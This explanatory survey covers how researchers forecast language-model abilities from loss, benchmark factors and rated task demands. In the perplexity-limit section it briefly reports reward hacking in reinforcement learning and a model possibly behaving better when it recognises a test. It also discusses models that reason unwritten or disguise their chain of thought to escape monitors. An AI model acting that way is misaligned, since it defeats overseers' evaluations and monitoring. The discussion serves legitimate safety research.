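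Several earlier studies had reported that task scores follow a straight line when plotted against a suitable transformation of the loss, which would allow the simplest kind of forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found a close fit for 18 of 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other tasks, scores sometimes fell as models grew, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Some of these failures may have occurred because the models were small and all guessing, in which case larger ones would show a trend. More worryingly, apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend for a task. A straight line in one laboratory's data is therefore weak evidence that another laboratory will find one.

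The training data seem to account for much of this. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn from small models, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This held across changes in scale, training settings, network design and tokenizer. It helps explain Du's result, since all of Du's models learned from the same mixture of text. But developers change their data with almost every new model, partly to improve particular abilities. A model trained on more computer code can be better at programming than another with the same average loss on general text.

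### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI successfully forecast one ability, GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, before the model had finished training. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, and a program passes only if it gives the right output on every test. OpenAI based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

Their method, which the company described in its technical report on GPT-4, avoided the problem in the ten-step example by working with logarithms. If a program needs ten correct steps, its pass rate is p¹⁰, but the logarithm of the pass rate is just 10 ln p, which changes steadily as p improves. The researchers assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems falls as a power of computing power C:

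average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are constants fitted to the small models. Suppose that a model passes 1 percent of the time and that each tenfold increase in computing power halves the left side of the formula. The pass rate then rises to 10, 32 and 56 percent after one, two and three such increases. The formula predicts this rise from the start, even though it looks sudden.

This works only if the small models sometimes succeed. A pass rate of zero has no finite logarithm, and estimating a pass rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how well small models had done on them. The report shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. The other predictions were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

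So the forecast passes the prediction test for one benchmark and one company's models trained by a consistent method, on an ability that small models already had in a weak form. The same report gives a counterexample, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Successive OpenAI models had done worse and worse on this task, so extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but it got every question right.

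### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI

In November 2026 the link between loss and ability became a policy question. In the essay that presented OpenAI's loss record, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then called on November 30 for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) notes that they suggested a measure but no number, deadline or arbiter.

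Pachocki argues that perplexity has kept its meaning while benchmarks have come and gone. As the loss of OpenAI's models fell, GPT-3.5 became capable of fluent conversation, GPT-4 made productive use of written reasoning, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. But he adds that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says more bluntly in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. This prediction is loose, since almost any striking new ability in that range would confirm it.

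Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company.

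| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

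A limit at 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. This is a serious defect for a safety limit, which needs the upper bound. Loss and score do move together over large differences, and every 2026 Claude model in the table is far ahead of the 2025 one on both. Small differences mean much less, since Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

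The gain in ability from a given drop in loss also seems to vary over time. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but 机器之心 notes that the capability index did not accelerate to the same extent. Pachocki expects the opposite eventually, arguing that smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence as loss approaches its unknown floor. Nobody can check this without an estimate of that floor.

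Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. A company near the limit could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. Any of these could make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by manipulating it. A company could look weak on a broad capability index only by selling a weaker product or lying about its results.

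The third objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would probably rely on smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score rather than the task. Kaplan offers some early evidence that larger base models behave better. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when it recognises a test.

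Other critics raise simpler objections. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Pachocki had already conceded much of this, including that written reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity. He and Kaplan both regard the measure as incomplete and disagree mostly about how much weight to give it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

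Perplexity may still be a good guide to how well a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, an ability that matters a great deal for oversight. Current models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can do hard tasks without a chain of thought leaves less for those monitors to check. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning shows.

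These results are a more specific reason for Pachocki's limit than general intelligence is. The limit would restrain unwritten reasoning, but new network designs could get around it, and it would do little about models that disguise what they write. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but replies that the monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects further evidence that the correlation is strong and asks every leading company to publish its base models' perplexities alongside the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. Outsiders could then check whether the relationship holds across companies.

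## The search for a general ability factor in language models

Evaluators who distrust loss as a guide to ability can start from test scores instead. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few underlying abilities might account for most of the scores. If so, evaluators could measure those abilities with a small number of tests and predict how a model would do on a new one. Psychologists have tried this with people for more than a century.

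### From school marks to a map of abilities

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. He proposed that the children differed in a single general ability, which he called g, and he developed factor analysis to test the idea. In its simplest form, a child's score x on a test, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, is

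x = λg + e

Here λ is the test's loading, meaning how strongly the score depends on g, and e is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. Nobody can observe g, but the formula restricts how the tests can correlate. If the e terms are unrelated to one another, two tests with loadings λ₁ and λ₂ must correlate at λ₁λ₂. Suppose French and music correlate at 0.72, French and arithmetic at 0.63, and music and arithmetic at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9 for French, 0.8 for music and 0.7 for arithmetic reproduce all three figures. This is only weak evidence for g, because three adjustable loadings can usually fit three correlations. Four tests have six correlations and only four loadings, so the theory can fail to fit the data.

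Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81 percent for French in this example. Across whole batteries of tests, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in people's scores. Similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, so psychologists added further factors. Many now use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, which puts g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and domain knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The scheme is a taxonomy, but researchers derived it from correlations among scores, and tests based on it help to predict school results and job performance.

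### One factor, three factors or two

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, applied factor analysis to 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public table of scores. One factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance, both there and among 88 models on an older set of language tests. Ilić also drew two separate sets of ten subtests at random and extracted a factor from each. Over 100 repetitions, the two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. One standard method of counting factors suggested a second, but Ilić rejected it because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and mattered most for only one test.

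In a later version, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac assigned twelve tests to four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and fitted that structure to 591 language models. The fit failed, giving two of the abilities negative unexplained variance, which is impossible. The data did fit a structure with a general factor, which accounted for 66 percent of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading. On these tests, at least, language models therefore do not differ from one another in the same ways people do. The battery had no spatial tests, and Ilić and Gignac cautiously named their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence.

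Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and instead found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (plain text prediction). These accounted for 82 percent of the variance. The statistical fit was poor (0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum), as expected with barely more models than tasks. Still, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at text prediction (−0.50), which a single factor could not explain.

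Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Burnell's battery included several that measure text prediction directly, and Ilić's had none, so Ilić could not have found a text-prediction factor. More recent leaderboard studies mostly support Ilić's result. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single factor, although two knowledge-heavy tests were correlated beyond what it explained. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75 percent of the variance in 156 models on ten benchmarks, and criticizes the benchmarks because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

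*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a related method called principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it does not account for error specific to each test. The first component captures about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which is only borderline significant, has positive weights for computer use and office tasks and negative weights for video understanding and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

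Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores, but an intervention of the kind Woodward describes could distinguish them. Anthropic's focus on programming is close to such an intervention, and the fact that its models did not automatically become exceptional at advanced mathematics is weak evidence for the contingent world. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are somewhat better evidence, although training on that data could still generalise widely.

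### Forecasting scores from other scores

A factor can be useful for forecasting even if nobody knows which explanation is right. Ordinary scaling laws need a family of models trained by one method at different sizes, and most researchers cannot afford to train one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 existing models from 21 families instead. They assumed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into a few shared abilities. With a single ability S, their two equations are

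S = θ log C + ν

ln(p/(1 − p)) = βS + α

C is the computing power used in training, and each family has its own constants θ and ν. In the other equation, p is the score on a difficult task, and β and α are the same for every family. Suppose two families each gain one unit of S for every tenfold increase in computing power, but one is half a unit lower at the same computing power. That family needs about 3.2 times as much computing power to reach the same ability as the other, but should then do equally well on the difficult task.

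Ruan and colleagues estimated the abilities from standard benchmarks. The largest component captured nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the top three together captured about 97 percent. Within each family, the main component rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. They did not need GPT-4's computing power, which is secret, because its ordinary benchmark scores were enough to place it on the scale. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from small models.

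Most of these predictions, however, were for existing models that the researchers had held out. The method also needs some scores as input, so for a model that nobody has trained yet, a developer would have to extrapolate from smaller models in the same family and assume that the linear trend continues.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

All of this becomes harder when benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum and their scores no longer show which is better. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of reasoning across many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version of 1,000 questions,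 HLE-Diamond, on which the independent tester Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68 percent in October. Models years apart often have no informative test in common, because the old tests are too easy for the new models and the new tests are too hard for the old ones.

Item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who sat different papers, offers a way round this. It places the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty b on the same scale. (This θ is unrelated to Ruan's constant.) The probability of a right answer is

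P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. Take a question with four options, so that c is 0.25, and let a be 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 63 percent of the time. A model two units weaker manages 34 percent, and one two units stronger 91 percent. But the difference between being four and six units stronger is only that between 98.7 and 99.8 percent, which is what saturation looks like in the formula.

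Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a simplified version to whole benchmarks:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is now the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. The method links models through the benchmarks they share. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and every slope is 1. Model X scores 50 percent on it, which puts X at 0. Model Y scores 88 percent, which puts Y at 2. Y also takes a hard benchmark and scores 27 percent, so the hard benchmark must have a difficulty of 3. Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73 percent, which puts Z at 4. The evaluator can now compare X and Z, even though they have never taken the same test, and can predict that Z would score 98 percent on the easy benchmark.

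Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers at once for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted for its reply to OpenAI about perplexity, uses this method. According to Epoch AI, the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

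The most capable models had been gaining about 0.55 of Ho's units a year, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the published scale. Extending that trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives a score of 166 to 170 for November 2026. Anthropic's version of the index put Fable 5.2 at 179.4. Anthropic's version and the published one may use different tests, but progress has probably been faster than the trend. Ho and colleagues show that a forecast made in September 2024 would also have been too low, because models that reason at length before answering arrived just afterwards. Forecasts from the index, like those from the loss record, are reliable only until developers change their methods.

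The meaning of the units is less clear. Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, because someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and still predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a straight line of progress could become a curve. This matters for any claim that AI progress is speeding up. Ho's team found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in about April 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none.

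A more mundane weakness of the index is that it uses the average score on each benchmark rather than the answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence without adding information.

### What the sample leaves out

The main obstacle to turning factors into laws is that factor analysis can detect only abilities on which models differ. If every model in a sample can do something, or none can, the scores on it do not vary, so they correlate with nothing and the ability drops out. For example, all current chatbots can write a grammatical English sentence, so a factor analysis of chatbots would not detect that ability. Ilić began with 60 subtests and kept only the 22 on which at least 80 percent of the models scored 26 percent or more, one point above guessing. Removing the others was sensible, since scores at chance level are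 mostly noise, but it also removed whatever most models of 2023 could not do.

Even the strength of a general factor depends on which models are in the sample. If two tests each have a loading of 0.9 on g, they correlate at 0.81 across all models. Among models of similar ability, where the standard deviation of g is a third as large, the same two tests correlate at only 0.32, because the variation due to g shrinks while the variation specific to each test does not.

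Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and programming, correlated at 0.68, not much below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. This weakens the claim that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular. But the range of model release dates probably raises these correlations. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A sample of models from 2020 to 2026 will contain a large general factor for much the same reason that a sample of people aged four to forty would.

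Psychologists face this problem too, but the human population changes slowly and nobody designs it. Companies decide which language models to build and release. Public leaderboards also contain many slightly altered copies of the same model, which is why Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591. A factor extracted from such a collection is an empirical regularity among one period's models, and it fails the stability test unless it reappears among the next period's models.

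### Whether the general factor is only size

Unlike people, models also have a known design parameter, their size, that strongly affects almost every score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that latent factor models and observational scaling laws both lead researchers to mistake a model's size for an ability. Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 reasoning tasks. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. The number of parameters accounted for 47 percent of the variation in that factor, more than in any other factor.

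In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, each ability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and each score depends on the abilities through an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. In this model, the dominant factor splits into three substantial ones, which account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. They roughly cover simple counting and parsing, tasks that need a feel for meaning (such as detecting sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps. Kearns held out one task at a time, fitted the lower 80 percent of its scores and predicted the top 20 percent. The model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone.

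These numbers support the argument less than they first appear to. The new model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be chance (p = 0.64). More seriously, Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it split the dominant factor in almost the same way, into 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the single factor disappeared because the curve changed, and adding size had little effect. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of equal size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect the amount of training text, which the analysis left out.

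The factor's correlation with model size may not be a flaw. If larger models are more able, even a perfect measure of general ability would correlate with size. The risk of mistaking size for ability matters most when comparing a large, poorly trained model with a small, well-trained one, because the larger model may not be the more able one.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, separate size from ability more carefully. They studied 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. In their model, each ability is the sum of a term for the family, which absorbs its data and design, and terms for the logarithms of its size and its training tokens. A statistical criterion favoured about four abilities. The team gave them meaning by choosing one benchmark to anchor each, so the number came from the data but the names did not.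 The abilities responded differently to scale:

| Ability | Effect of more parameters | Effect of more training text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Following instructions | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language | 0.66 | 0.45 |

If this pattern holds, a single measure of ability is not enough to decide how to spend a computing budget. For about a tenth of Chinchilla's budget, Cai and colleagues calculate that the best model for mathematics has 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, and the best for common sense has 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens. The direction of this difference is more believable than its size, and the recommendations are too extreme to follow literally. The formula is almost a straight line in the logarithms, so the optimum tends to fall at the edge of whatever range the researchers allow, as both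 token counts do here. Hoffmann's formula avoids this because its two penalties shrink at a diminishing rate.

The model does better as a forecasting tool. Cai's team withheld larger language models, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, fitted the model to the rest, and calculated ranges meant to contain the true score 95 percent of the time. Nearly all of the ranges contained it. They were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, where scores do not rise consistently with size. However, all of these forecasts were for families whose smaller members the team had already included in the fit.

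### Taxonomies chosen in advance

Expert groups have avoided the sampling problem by choosing the abilities first. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and long-term memory storage, and weights each at 10 percent. A score of 100 percent means matching a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both scored almost nothing on long-term memory storage. Factor analysis of those models could not have revealed this shared gap, because the method relies on differences between models.

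A gap like this supports the rough prediction that the model will fail at work that requires remembering last month's instructions, unless someone supplies them again. The total score predicts much less, since two models could both score 57 percent with quite different strengths. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model is a reason to doubt that progress in one category of human ability will carry over to neighbouring tasks the way it does for people.

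The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, also from 2025, cover nine domains, including vision, social interaction and the handling of objects, with five levels in each. Experts assign the levels by comparing published evidence with written descriptions. Because the top level corresponds to human performance, a government can compare the levels with an occupation's requirements to see which parts of the job AI cannot yet do. But the levels are so broad that several generations of models could fall within one, and the scheme provides no way to predict when a system will reach the next.

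Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework lists ten cognitive faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and social cognition. It proposes testing systems on tasks for each faculty and comparing the results with those of a broad sample of adults. The comparison would show whether a model outperforms most people on a given set of tests, but not whether the tests measure the same faculty in a model as in a person, which is the old problem of construct validity.

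The three schemes remain taxonomies because none of them specifies how one quantity depends on another. To predict whether a model will succeed at a new task, an evaluator would also need to know how much of each ability the task requires. Some researchers have begun to rate tasks on scales with fixed demand levels for this purpose.

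## Rating task demands to predict success and failure: the ADeLe scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt so far to predict a model's successes and failures from rated task demands. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, with a long supplement of further tests.

The ADeLe paper argues that a model's average score on an ordinary benchmark is almost no help in predicting how it will do on a single question. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that figure doesn't help predict which problems the model will get wrong, even when one is obviously easy and another obviously hard.

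Zhou and colleagues illustrate the alternative with four abilities. Suppose a model has levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but the task needs level 4 of the second and the model has only 2. They predict that the model will fail and identify the second ability as the reason. Their actual system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales.

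### How the tasks get their ratings

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two measure what makes a task harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the task has already appeared on the internet or in a textbook, and volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, so it is 75 percent for a question with four options.

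For each scale, a written rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks at each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally looks for a marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. This puzzle might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues tied each level to how few people can do a task. At level l, a random group of 10^l people should have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who succeeds, which means about 3 people in 1,000 can do a level 3 task and 3 in 100,000 can do a level 5 task. The team used this as a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics, and based it partly on statistics about how many people complete each stage of education, rather than measuring the proportions by giving the tasks to thousands of people.

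OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated every item on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated 50 items for each scale, with three people rating each item, and settled large differences by discussion. The index of agreement compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would produce. A value of 1 means identical ratings, and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final consensus averaged 0.86.

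All five human raters co-authored the study, so they probably understood the rubrics better than outsiders would. Their ratings also sometimes differed widely from GPT-4o's. For a question about the results of fertilisation, they put the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4. Still, the results did not depend heavily on the choice of rating model. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with the human consensus at 0.83 and gave predictions almost as good as GPT-4o's. A much smaller Llama model reached 0.74, and its predictions were somewhat worse.

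### From answers to an ability profile

The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them from the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. The team kept 16,108 of the original 21,996 items, removing those that GPT-4o judged ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and those on which two AI graders disagreed. This cleaning was sensible, but it probably made success on the remaining questions easier to predict than success on what real users ask. The team then ran 15 models on these questions, from the old Babbage-002, which got 10 percent right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84 percent.

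Abilities are hard to measure separately because almost every question requires more than one. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, the team used only items whose level on that scale was at least as high as their level on every other scale, which left 3,785 items. They plotted a model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest model in the study, that level was 4.3.

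Unlike an average score, this number doesn't depend on how many items the test has at each level. The same Llama model got 62 percent of those 3,785 items right. If someone filled the test with extra copies of the level-5 items, the model's average would drop below 40 percent, but its success rate at each level and its ability score would not change. The ability score also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, whereas scores from factor analysis and item response theory can change with the sample of models.

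The method is weakest at the top of the scale. The battery has few level-5 items, and the best models still get many of them right, so their fitted curves extend past the data. To constrain the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give that assumption half the total weight in the fit. An ability score of 6 or 7 for a strong model therefore partly reflects the assumption.

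A model's profile consists of all 18 abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on the model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained most in logic and mathematics, but they also improved at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though the last result is based on only about 300 items. In both families for which the team compared sizes, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

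### Forecasting answers to new questions

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest takes a question's 19 ratings and returns the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Each model gets its own forest, which takes about four seconds to train. They compared this method with two predictors that use the wording of the question. One was a random forest given word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

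They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The supplement adds simpler predictors for comparison, including one that uses only GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The figures for the two text-based predictors come from the preprint, and the rest come from the *Nature* version.

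| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

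The predictor based on the ratings only matches the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but it does better on new benchmarks, which is the case that matters for deployment. In the preprint, its predicted success rates were also closer to the actual rates there, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Even so, an AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one success and one failure, the predictor gives the failure the higher chance of success about a quarter of the time.

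The single difficulty rating is a more revealing comparison than the fine-tuned Llama, which it slightly beats on new benchmarks. There it also achieves about four-fifths of the full system's improvement over guessing. For reasoning models, the extra scales hardly help. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model, the single rating scored 0.703 and 0.710 on new benchmarks, compared with the preprint's figures of 0.691 and 0.703 for the full set of ratings. For GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning at length, the full set scored much higher than the single rating, at 0.826 compared with 0.733. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the result for reasoning models is probably the better guide to current systems.

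Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for new benchmarks to limits of the battery. They say it has too few questions that are hard enough for reasoning models to fail, and its benchmarks overlap too little in their demands. They expect broader and harder items to make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks. That is plausible, and somebody could test it by adding such items and repeating the experiment.

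Publicity for the study has made its results sound stronger than they are. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, says that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88 percent accurate on new tasks. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on new items from familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of forecasts that were correct. On new tasks, the preprint reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o.

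The system also cannot predict a model's performance until someone has run that model on thousands of rated items, so it passes the prediction test for unfamiliar questions but not for unfamiliar models. Scaling laws, by contrast, can forecast the average loss of a model that nobody has trained yet, but they don't predict how it will do on individual questions.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

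Evaluators can also use the ratings to examine a benchmark before running any model on it. Zhou and colleagues check whether a benchmark is sensitive, meaning that its items cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and specific, meaning that they require little of any other ability. Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked one or the other. A set of questions from Chinese civil service exams, presented as a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on almost every other scale. Several tests of reasoning about time had such a narrow range of demands that they could barely distinguish a good model from a better one.

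Others have reached similar conclusions by reading the benchmark papers. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in the definitions, tasks and scoring that undermined claims based on the benchmarks. They recommend, among other things, that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure and measure only that. ADeLe offers a way to quantify how well a benchmark meets the second requirement. BetterBench, an earlier checklist of 46 good practices for benchmarks, dealt mostly with documentation, reproducibility and statistics and left construct validity as an open problem.

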